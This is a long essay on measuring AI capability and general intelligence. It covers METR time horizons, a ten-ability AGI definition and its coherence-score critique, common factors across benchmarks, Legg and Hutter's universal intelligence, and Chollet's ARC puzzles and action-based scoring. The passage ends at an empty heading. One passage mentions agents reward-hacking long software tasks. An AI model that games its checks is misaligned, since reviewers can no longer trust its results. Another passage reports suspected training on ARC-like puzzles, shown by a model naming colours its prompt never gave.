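Time horizons would be easiest to interpret if each doubling of human time made tasks harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's results for 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula, which relates difficulty to human time, with a flexible curve fitted to the data. Tasks that take people about 30 minutes were hardly harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. A model's horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with little improvement, while an equal tenfold rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes much more. Their curve also predicted success on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's line did.

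The human times are uncertain too, especially for the longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR used an expert's figure instead of timed attempts for 29% of tasks. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate. METR's chart is therefore stronger evidence about the pace of progress than about what any one model can do.

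Long software tasks have one advantage over the eight rooms, which is that agents rarely complete them by accident. The steering agent sometimes ends in room 3 when the tester asks for another room. An agent asked for a database is much less likely to produce a working image classifier, and a program that does nothing will never produce one. The baseline is therefore close to zero, so an agent's success rate on such tasks is almost the same as its sensitivity to the request. Success on these tasks is good evidence of control, provided that reviewers catch the reward hacks.

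It isn't clear how far the results apply to other kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other benchmarks, including some for self-driving and for operating a computer, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

Models seem particularly weak at tasks without a checkable answer. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its staff then judged. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of them useful, and that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations,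 whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it. METR had only a few tasks of this kind, so it can't yet say how quickly models are improving at them.

Naam compared METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's research tasks. At 80% success, Faisal gives his estimates of the real horizon as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from the chart are 33 times as long for OpenAI (roughly nine hours) and 41 times as long for Google (roughly six hours). Naam based these longer figures on estimates that convert scores on Epoch's index into time horizons, not on METR's measurements. Some of the staff's tasks may also have been impossible, which would make the estimates of the real horizons too short. Even if the conversion were off by a factor of two or three, most of the gap would remain unexplained.

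### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

METR tests a narrow range of work in depth, while *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) aims for breadth. It defines an AGI as a machine that does at least as well as a well-educated adult in both "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the range of things the adult can do and how well she does them.

Hendrycks and colleagues decide which abilities count using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's scores on many mental tests correlate. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, and these into narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each 10% of the total score. Under their definition, a machine that scores 100% is an AGI.

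| | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, which means learning something from recent experience and keeping it. One test is whether a machine later applies a user's corrections without a reminder. Ordinary office workers do this every day, so testing it reveals a weakness that a set of difficult exam questions would miss.

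Hendrycks and colleagues describe the abilities and give example tasks rather than a fixed list, so a tester can use whatever good tests exist at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train a model on the answers, but it also means that two testers could give the same model different scores.

The framework excludes physical skills and the specialised knowledge that particular jobs require. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are measuring human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", so their score does not forecast how much work machines will take over. The score for each ability is also capped. GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics, so a later model could prove a famous theorem without scoring any higher.

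### Averages and weak spots

A total of 57% could come from a machine that is mediocre at everything or from one that is excellent at some things and very poor at others. For example, a machine that scores 60% in all ten domains and one that scores 100% in six domains and 0% in four both have an arithmetic mean of 60%. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 60% for the first machine and 0% for the second, because a single zero makes the product zero.

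Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean is the wrong choice, because it lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. In people, abilities depend on each other. Reasoning, for example, needs working memory. Fourati therefore uses a family of averages that includes both the arithmetic and the geometric mean:

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

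The scores are *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, and *p* determines how far a strong score can offset a weak one, with a lower *p* allowing less offsetting. The formula gives the arithmetic mean at *p* = 1, the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, the harmonic mean at *p* = −1, and the lowest score as *p* approaches −∞. Fourati averages the result over every *p* from −1 to 1 to get the coherence score.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Coherence score |
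|---|---|---|---|
| 60% in all ten domains | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 100% in six, 0% in four | 60% | 0% | about 16% |

Applying the coherence score to the results of Hendrycks and colleagues lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58%, the total that Fourati uses, to 24%. It also changes which improvements matter most. If GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from zero to 30% of the maximum, its arithmetic mean would rise only from 57% to 60%, but its geometric mean would rise from 0% to 54%.

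Fourati is right that the arithmetic mean hides something important, but the coherence score depends on an arbitrary choice. The formula doesn't work when a score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% instead of 0%. A number a thousand times smaller would have given 8%.

Combining scores also requires deciding which abilities are essential. A deaf adult might score 100% in nine domains and 0% in auditory processing. Her arithmetic mean would be 90%, but her geometric mean would be 0% and her coherence score would be below 40%. Few people would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. A zero for reasoning would be much more serious than a zero for hearing, but both lower the coherence score by the same amount.

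Fourati offers some outside support for GPT-5's score of 24% by noting that it is closer than 58% to the 10% and 18% that versions of the model achieved on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. This is weak evidence because percentages on unrelated tests don't share a scale, and the match would have disappeared if the puzzles had been easier.

In the eight rooms, the stone, the agent that always walks to room 1 and the random agent all score 12.5% when the tester asks for each room equally often. Their geometric means are 1.8%, 0% and 12.5%, which puts the random agent well ahead, although it follows requests no better than the stone does. It scores higher because it has the same low success rate for every room. For a given average, the geometric mean is highest when the success rates are equal, whether they result from skill or luck.

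### A common factor in model scores

Psychologists often use "general intelligence" differently, to mean a single factor, *g*, that lies behind performance on all kinds of mental tests. Charles Spearman proposed this factor in 1904 after observing that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Krakauer notes that one common factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores, and he looked for a similar factor among language models.

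He collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, although 58% of the entries were missing. Nineteen models had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, science, coding and two levels of mathematics. He rescaled the scores so that each benchmark contributed one unit of variation, making five in total, and then found the weighted sum of scores that captured the most variation. This sum captured 4.5 units, or 90%.

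This looks like a stronger general factor than people have, but it may just reflect overall improvement over time. As Krakauer points out, early models are bad at everything and later ones are good at everything, so scores on any two benchmarks correlate. If a company improved five unrelated programs at the same pace and sold them as a bundle, successive versions of the bundle would also show a strong common factor. He also notes that models learn from much the same text. An earlier analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac found a common factor that explained 66% of the variation. They preferred to call this factor general achievement.

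The factor may also be weakening. On a set of four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onward, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that a second factor is appearing, which separates models that search deeply for an answer from those that recall a lot, but he accepts that four models are too few to confirm this.

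More recent results are at least consistent with some specialisation. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Epoch's overall index with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra also leads in mathematics, with 170, but trails Fable in software engineering, 164 to 167. The overall index is enough to rank the two models, but the software engineering scores are more useful for choosing one to write code.

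A common factor describes a group of models, so it can't show whether any one of them is generally intelligent. A group could have a very strong common factor even if every model in it were poor at everything.

### Generality and capability

In 2021, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed measuring a single agent's generality separately from its capability. They plot the agent's success rate against task difficulty. Capability is the area under the curve, and generality is greater when the curve falls more abruptly. A perfectly general agent succeeds at every task up to some level of difficulty and fails at every harder one.

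Suppose the two machines with an arithmetic mean of 60% are tested on the ten domains, each with the same number of tasks at each of ten difficulty levels. The first machine solves everything up to level 6 in every domain, so its success rate is 100% up to level 6 and zero above it. The second solves everything in six domains and nothing in the other four, so its success rate is 60% at every level. Both have a capability of 6 levels, but the first is perfectly general and the second is a specialist.

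This seems better than combining the two qualities in one number. A coherence score of 16% could belong to the specialist or to a machine that scores 16% in every domain, but an employer with work in one of the specialist's six domains would much prefer the specialist. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied their measures to people, other animals and AI systems, they found that capability and generality do not always go together, and that some highly capable agents are very specialised.

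METR's curve is of the same type, with difficulty measured by how long a task takes humans. A small β means that the success rate falls gradually as difficulty rises, so generality is low and the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is wide. GPT-5's results on tasks of about two hours are consistent with this reading, since it always solved some and never solved others.

The result depends on how the tester measures difficulty. If she ranked tasks by how often the tested agent fails at them, a completely erratic specialist would look perfectly general, because the tasks it can't do would be the difficult ones by definition. She therefore needs a scale that doesn't depend on that agent's failures. Human working time is a reasonable choice, but it measures difficulty relative to people. A copying task that takes a person a week counts as very hard, even if any computer could do it in a second.

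### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, called the release the start of "the AGI era". "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test, and compares Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed.

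Astra's scores varied widely between benchmarks. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. On the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on its harness.

Within days of these statements, OpenAI also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model generated the proof, and the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it. The AGI Society sensibly points out that what several systems can do together is not evidence of what any one of them can do.

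GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 had already met Turing's standard, by winning most of their imitation games, before Brockman and Huang made their claims, but other standards had not been met. Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, which a language model can't do without a robot. Gary Marcus responded to Huang's statement by pointing to a list of ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage had drawn up. They would count success at eight of the ten as strong evidence that a system is general.

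To count as generally intelligent under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, Astra would have to match a well-educated adult in all ten domains. Its mathematics can't raise its score above GPT-5's, because GPT-5 already had full marks in that domain. The most important evidence would be a test of whether Astra can store long-term memories. GPT-5 scored zero on this, and the AGI Society's list of headline results doesn't include such a test.

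OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a demanding standard, because much valuable work is physical, such as nursing and building, and even in desk work a system would have to outperform people, not just match them. Hong's results are evidence against Brockman's claim, because the later GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of an employee's standard at Epoch. Epoch is a single employer, so this is limited evidence about most of the economy. But Brockman's claim is hard to defend under the charter's definition without evidence from many more workplaces.

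*Levels of AGI* (2023), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes replacing the yes-or-no question with a scale. The scale separates the breadth of a system's abilities from its performance and leaves out physical tasks. A general system is "Emerging" if it is at least as good as an unskilled person over a wide range of tasks, and "Competent" if it is at least as good as the median skilled adult at most of them. Higher levels require it to match the top 10% of skilled adults, then the top 1%, and finally to outperform everyone. The paper placed ChatGPT at the Emerging level in 2023, so by its definition a form of AGI existed three years before Huang said AGI had arrived.

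Whether Astra has reached the second level, Competent, depends on which tasks make up "most". Astra is far above the median skilled adult on well-specified software and mathematics, but METR's November results suggest that models still do worse than people on work that needs judgement. A tester who gave such work half the weight could reasonably deny that Astra is Competent.

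## Intelligence as average success over all possible environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter try to measure intelligence without having the tester choose the tasks or how much each one counts. They include every environment that a computer could simulate and give more weight to those that a shorter program can describe. Informally, they say that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Chen counts this definition among those closest to a consensus.

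### Goals as rewards

Many agents don't understand language, so a tester can't tell them which room to go to. Legg and Hutter therefore use rewards, as an animal trainer does. In each cycle, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's task is always to collect as much reward as possible. Different environments reward different things, so the same framework covers winning at chess and ending up in room 3.

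The value of a policy in an environment is its expected total reward there. Totals can be misleading if some agents learn slowly. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but the explorer overtakes it after 640 cycles. Which is better depends on how much later rewards count. Legg and Hutter make this part of each environment's definition by admitting only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1.

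A single environment is never enough to test an agent's intelligence. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) proves that, if agents and environments have no randomness, then for any agent and any environment, some agent that ignores everything it observes earns exactly the same reward. It only has to repeat the first agent's actions in order.

### Weighting by program length

Computers can simulate infinitely many environments, so a tester can't give them all the same weight and have the weights add up to 1. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments. They appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence, and point out that IQ tests rely on it too. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits these numbers but gives 58 next, and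 58 is a wrong answer on an IQ test only because the rule behind it is more complicated.

To measure simplicity, they use Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A typical random string of the same length has no program much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of program halves an environment's weight, so the universal intelligence of a policy π is

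Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

where *V*(π, μ) is the policy's value in environment μ, and the sum covers every computable environment with bounded rewards.

Suppose there were only two environments, whose shortest programs are 3 and 5 bits long. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. A narrow agent scores 1 in the simpler environment and 0 in the other, while a versatile agent scores 0.5 and 1:

Narrow: 1/8 × 1 + 1/32 × 0 = 0.125

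Versatile: 1/8 × 0.5 + 1/32 × 1 = 0.094

The versatile agent has the higher unweighted average, 0.75 against 0.5, but the lower weighted average, because a point in the simpler environment counts four times as much.

Legg and Hutter use the formula to rank some agents without calculating exact scores. An agent that acts at random comes near the bottom. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which is highly capable but only at chess, ranks below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards after which observations, because the table helps in far more environments. A program that looks further ahead ranks higher still. For example, an agent that considers only the next reward will hardly ever climb a playground slide if resting at the bottom earns a little, climbing earns nothing and sliding down earns 16 times as much as resting.

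No agent can score higher than AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment, weights each by its simplicity and by how well it fits what has happened so far, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter don't know how well a person would score. They suggest that some learning algorithms might score nearly as well as a person, because so much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

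### From a formula to a test

Since no program can calculate *K* for every environment, Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimated the score by sampling. As environments, they used random programs in a slightly extended version of BF, a programming language with only eight instructions. Every extra bit halves the chance of generating a particular program, so short programs come up more often without anyone having to calculate *K*. They discarded programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle. They also ran each program twice, the second time with the sign of its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random has an expected score of zero.

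They tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. In trials of 100,000 cycles, the random agent scored lowest, and an agent that tracks the average reward for each action but ignores its observations scored second lowest. Three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns how good each action is in each situation, did better. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation to AIXI, scored highest, but it learned slowly and lost its advantage in shorter trials.

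Legg and Veness had expected this order. That is reassuring, but it is weak evidence that the test measures intelligence. Several of these agents are refinements of one another, so a much cruder test might have ranked them the same way.

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) avoids the problem with *K* by using Levin's *Kt*, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length and is computable. The reference machine is a small language model, and the programs are prompts, such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". A prompt takes more bits if the model gives it a lower probability. In the test, an AI model gets the start of a sequence and has to produce the next five terms.

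Hernández-Orallo gave 51 such problems to twelve models. Success fell as *Kt* rose, with a correlation of −0.79, and the models' scores correlated at 0.76 with Epoch's index. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, dropped below a one in three chance of success at about 190 bits, and the hardest problem was at 380, so the test can still measure stronger models. But it only tests prediction. Legg and Hutter criticised Hernández-Orallo's original 1998 version for the same reason, since an agent that only has to continue sequences never needs to explore or plan.

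### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the machine that runs it. Switching machines can lengthen each shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, because the new machine can run a translator for the old one. This limits how much the weights can change, but the ranking of agents can still change. In the two-environment example, if the shortest programs on another machine are 5 bits for the first environment and 3 bits for the second, the versatile agent now scores higher, 0.141 to 0.031.

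*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an agent's score can depend almost entirely on the choice of reference machine. It describes an environment in which one first action leads to "heaven", where the reward is always the maximum, and any other leads to "hell", where the reward is always zero. With a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, an agent that starts with the right action scores more than 0.999, and every other agent scores less than 0.001. If the right action is to stay still, a stone gets a nearly perfect score. The paper also proves that any computable policy, including doing nothing, gets a score as close to the maximum as you like under some reference machine.

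AIXI has the same weakness because it uses a reference machine to form its expectations. With a badly chosen machine, it expects that departing from some arbitrary routine will mean no reward ever again, so it never tries anything else while the routine yields even a little reward. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites it as a notable case in which AIXI fails to learn to act optimally. Such an AIXI can score close to the minimum when its intelligence is measured with a more ordinary reference machine.

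The obvious reply is that these machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter propose using only simple ones. Legg and Veness found that small changes to their machine made little difference to their results, but they tried only one basic machine. They also suggest letting agents practise on sample environments first, which would give a good learner the chance to discover that staying still is rewarded. Nobody has found a principled way to say which machines are natural. One proposal is to require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects that this only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine.

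Short translators wouldn't give much protection anyway. The designer can give the heaven-or-hell environment 99.9% of the weight by making every other program only about ten bits longer. A translator between two everyday programming languages is far longer than ten bits.

Hernández-Orallo's results suggest that the choice of machine matters less among those people would actually use. When models were ranked by the difficulty at which their success falls to one in three, GPT-5.6 Sol came first and Claude Opus 5 second, whether the reference model was Qwen3 or Phi-4, each with 14 billion parameters. Claude Fable 5.1 came fifth with Qwen3 and third with Phi-4. Some of that change may come from the problems, because the two reference models certified different sets of them.

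### How much simple environments count

Alexander objects that an agent's score depends almost completely on its performance in environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost every environment is more complex than that. Alexander doesn't prove that these simple environments dominate the score, and the claim is only partly right. The weights add up to no more than 1, so a finite number of environments must have nearly all of the weight. But the cut-off could be far above 100 bits. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight but can also nearly double the number of environments, so the complex ones may together have much of the total weight.

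Legg and Veness's sample suggests the same. Less than 40% of their programs had ten instructions or fewer, and a significant share had 20 or more (at least 60 bits). But they had discarded programs that lacked an instruction to read or write, which would have removed many of the shortest.

A simple environment can also be difficult. The rules of Go fit on a page, but learning to play it well takes years, so a high score in a simple environment can be impressive. Legg and Hutter also describe a very complex environment that is easy, because it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Alexander's objection is still partly right, because the formula can rank an agent that fails completely in one of two environments above an agent that copes with both.

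Alexander instead proposes comparing two agents by a vote, in which each environment counts as one vote for the agent that earns more reward there, regardless of the margin. Because there are infinitely many environments, the method needs a rule for which sets of environments are large enough to win. Suitable rules exist under which no single environment decides the result, but mathematicians have proved that nobody can write one down. The method is useful for proving theorems about intelligence, but it can't be used to compare two real agents.

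### Is Occam's razor a good reason?

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025), economists who study decisions under uncertainty, reject giving simpler environments more weight. They know of no serious foundation for the belief that such environments are more likely to be real. The world contains complex things such as cells, families and nations as well as elementary particles.

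Their complaint that "simplicity" is vague is also unfair to Legg and Hutter, whose definition is exact once someone has chosen a reference machine. But an exact definition is no reason to expect environments to be simple. Any set of weights over infinitely many environments has to favour some of them, as Legg and Hutter could reply, but this doesn't explain why the favoured ones should be those with short programs, or why each extra bit should halve the weight.

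Decision theory has rules for comparing options without weights. Under the maximin rule, the best option is the one with the highest worst-case result. Under the minimax regret rule, it is the one whose largest shortfall from the best available option is smallest. The versatile agent in the two-environment example ranks first under both rules. Its worst result is 0.5, compared with 0 for the narrow agent, and its largest shortfall is 0.5, compared with 1 for the narrow agent.

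However, neither rule can rank agents over all computable environments. Every agent's worst result is zero, because one environment never gives any reward. Every agent's regret can also come arbitrarily close to 1, because for any agent, some environment rewards only a long series of actions that the agent is extremely unlikely to take. Dominitz and Manski would consider only realistic environments, and they regard the ability to specify a realistic set as central to intelligence. This restriction is sensible for someone making a decision, but in a measure of intelligence it means that the tester again chooses the environments.

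### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some critics have argued that universal intelligence is impossible because of the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, roughly, any two search methods do equally well on average over all possible problems if every problem counts equally.

Suppose the tester names one of the eight rooms on Monday and another, possibly the same, on Tuesday. The agent hears Monday's request and must already be in the right room when Tuesday's request comes. If all 64 possible pairs of requests are equally likely, an agent that returns to Monday's room is right for 8 of them, or 12.5%. An agent that moves to the next room along, or follows any other rule, has the same success rate, because Monday's request carries no information about Tuesday's.

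Now suppose that the 8 pairs with a repeated room share half of the probability, and the other 56 share the rest. The agent that returns to Monday's room is then right 50% of the time, and the agent that moves along is right 7% of the time.

Legg and Hutter correctly reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't weight environments equally. The theorem does imply that experience is useless unless some regularities are more likely than others, so ranking agents by general intelligence requires some view of which environments matter more. But it doesn't show that general intelligence is impossible in the actual world, which has plenty of regularities for an agent to learn.

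Leike and Hutter prove a related result that doesn't involve weights. For any agent and any rival that behaves differently, there is a computable environment in which the agent earns the maximum reward from the moment their actions diverge and the rival earns nothing. So no rival can do at least as well as the agent in every environment and better in some, even if the agent does nothing.

### Where control enters

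Control accounts for the differences between agents' scores, although Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't mention it. If an environment gives the same reward whatever the agent does, every policy has the same value there, so the environment adds the same amount to every score. Suppose the two-environment example also had an environment with a 2-bit program that always gives a reward of 1. Both scores would rise by 0.25, to 0.375 for the narrow agent and 0.344 for the versatile one, and the gap between them would still be 0.031.

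Any difference between two agents' scores must therefore come from environments in which actions affect the reward, but most of each score can be reward the agent would have received whatever it did. The versatile agent's score was 75% of the narrow agent's before the change and is 92% of it afterwards, although neither agent has improved.

Legg and Veness's test removes most of this free reward. Reversing the signs of the rewards cancels any reward that arrives regardless of the agent's actions. The test also discards programs with no instruction to read input, because they can't respond to what the agent does.

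But influence over reward can come from a fixed habit. Suppose each of the eight rooms has its own environment, which tells the agent the name of the room and pays 1 for ending there. The scores depend on the lengths of the eight programs:

| | All eight programs 6 bits | Room 1's program 3 bits, the others 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | 0.016 | 0.116 |
| Always walks to room 1 | 0.016 | 0.125 |
| Random | 0.016 | 0.016 |
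| Steering | 0.100 | 0.105 |

When the programs are equally long, only the steering agent stands out. When room 1 has a much shorter program, it carries 95% of the weight, and the stone scores higher than the steering agent, as it did on the lopsided benchmark. Universal intelligence is still a kind of success rate, but program lengths set the weights instead of the tester's mix of requests. Legg and Hutter could answer that a stone would do badly over the full range of environments if program lengths were measured on any sensible machine, which is plausible but depends on what counts as sensible.

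Success and control differ most for an agent that tries to get as little reward as possible, which Leike and Hutter call AIXI's "twin sister". It gets the lowest possible score, but scoring that low is as hard as scoring the maximum, because reversing the rewards would turn one agent into the other. The low score is appropriate for someone who wants the reward, but it greatly understates how much the agent can affect what happens. The distance from a random agent's score, in either direction, would be a better guide to that. A measure based on the agent's own preferences would rate the twin highly.

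## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new tasks

Legg and Hutter's measure counts the reward an agent earns, regardless of how it gained the ability to earn it. A program that learns by itself how to win at chess gets the same credit for winning as one whose designers wrote in every good move. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that the two programs shouldn't get equal credit. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, so a tester has to consider how much an agent knew at the start and how much it practiced, in addition to its final performance.

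### How to buy skill

Suppose two people score 80% in a Spanish exam, one after ten years of lessons and the other after six weeks. They are equally good at Spanish, but the second is probably better at learning languages. That conclusion would be less certain if she already spoke Italian.

Chollet argues that developers can give a machine as much skill as they like by building in knowledge, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, or by supplying so much training data that almost every later case resembles one in the data. The machine may be very useful, but its score mostly reflects the developers' work and the size of the data set. Block made a similar point about his lookup machine, whose programmers had thought of all its puns.

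Chollet measures intelligence over a scope, meaning a chosen range of tasks. For each task, he fixes a level of skill and asks what it took to get there. Priors are the information about the solution that the system had before it started, and experience is the information it picked up while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the training examples don't supply. Leaving aside some weights, a system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks of

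generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Suppose the training examples leave out half the solution to a task. A system that starts with 10% of the information it needs and picks up another 20% scores 0.5 ÷ 0.3, or about 1.7. One that starts with 40% and picks up the same 20% reaches the same skill but scores 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.8.

Like Legg and Hutter, Chollet measures information by program length, so nobody can calculate these quantities exactly. A tester can instead choose tasks for which everyone starts with about the same knowledge. Chollet tried to do this with a set of puzzles he published alongside the definition.

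### Puzzles that developers can't prepare for

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes these puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver gets two attempts to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle follows a different rule. Solvers need only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as a grasp of objects, simple shapes and small numbers, which children typically have before the age of four.

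Language models' scores on the puzzles rose only from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that Chollet co-founded to run the tests. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. The winner of that year's competition scored 24% on it, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the next winner scored 91.25%.

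Part of this progress may come from training on similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how developers could ask a model to invent such puzzles and solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning, repeating this millions of times. The hidden test puzzles would then be new, but not very different from ones the model had practised. The foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 received a puzzle as bare numbers and wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. Those are the colours ARC uses, and the prompt hadn't mentioned them. This is good evidence that the model had been exposed to ARC puzzles before, but it doesn't show how much that exposure helped.

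### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize (2026) released on 25 March, consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic idea, and later levels combine it with others. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and tried to make each game different from existing games and from the others in the set. 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, and keeps the last 55 for its competition.

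The designers of these games tested them with programs that played up to a million random moves, and required that random play not beat any level after the first. The baseline is therefore close to zero, as it is for METR's long software tasks, so an agent that completes a whole game almost certainly did not do so by luck.

### Scoring by actions

An agent's score on a level depends on how many actions it takes compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time:

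level score = (human actions ÷ agent's actions)²

If the human figure is 10 actions, an agent that takes 100 earns (10 ÷ 100)², or 1%, and one that takes 20 earns 25%. Without the squaring, they would earn 10% and 50%, and the ARC Prize Foundation thought 50% was too generous for taking twice as many actions. In an official run, the slower agent would have scored zero, because the foundation decided at launch to save money by stopping models at five times the human figure.

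The score for a game is an average of its level scores, weighted by level number. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. An agent that completes only the first four can't score more than 10/15, or 66.7%, however efficiently it plays. The final score is the average over all the games.

An agent that beats the human figure can score up to 115% on a level, which can make up for a slightly poor score on another, but its score for the whole game can't exceed 100%. The formula printed in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give 115%. An agent reaches this cap by using about 7% fewer actions than people, so using half as many actions earns no more.

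The eight-room example shows what this kind of score rewards. Suppose the tester hides a prize in one room and leaves it there for five levels. Each level starts in the corridor, and entering a room counts as one action. People remember which rooms they have tried, so on the first level they need one to eight entries, all equally likely. ARC Prize uses the upper of the two middle values as the median, so the human figure would be 5. On later levels people go straight to the prize, so the figure is 1. A forgetful agent picks a room at random every time and needs eight entries on average. Suppose it takes exactly eight on each level, and nobody stops it early.

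| | Finds the prize | Entries on level 1 | Entries on each later level | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the room beforehand | 100% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Keeps track | 100% | 5 | 1 | 100% |
| Forgets | 100% | 8 | 8 | 4% |

All three agents would have the same success rate. The action score correctly distinguishes the forgetful agent, which never learns anything, but it gives 100% both to the agent that learned where the prize was and to the one that was told. A tester who counts actions from the first move can't detect what an agent already knew, so the score measures intelligence in Chollet's sense only if the games are equally new to everyone.

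### The people behind the baseline

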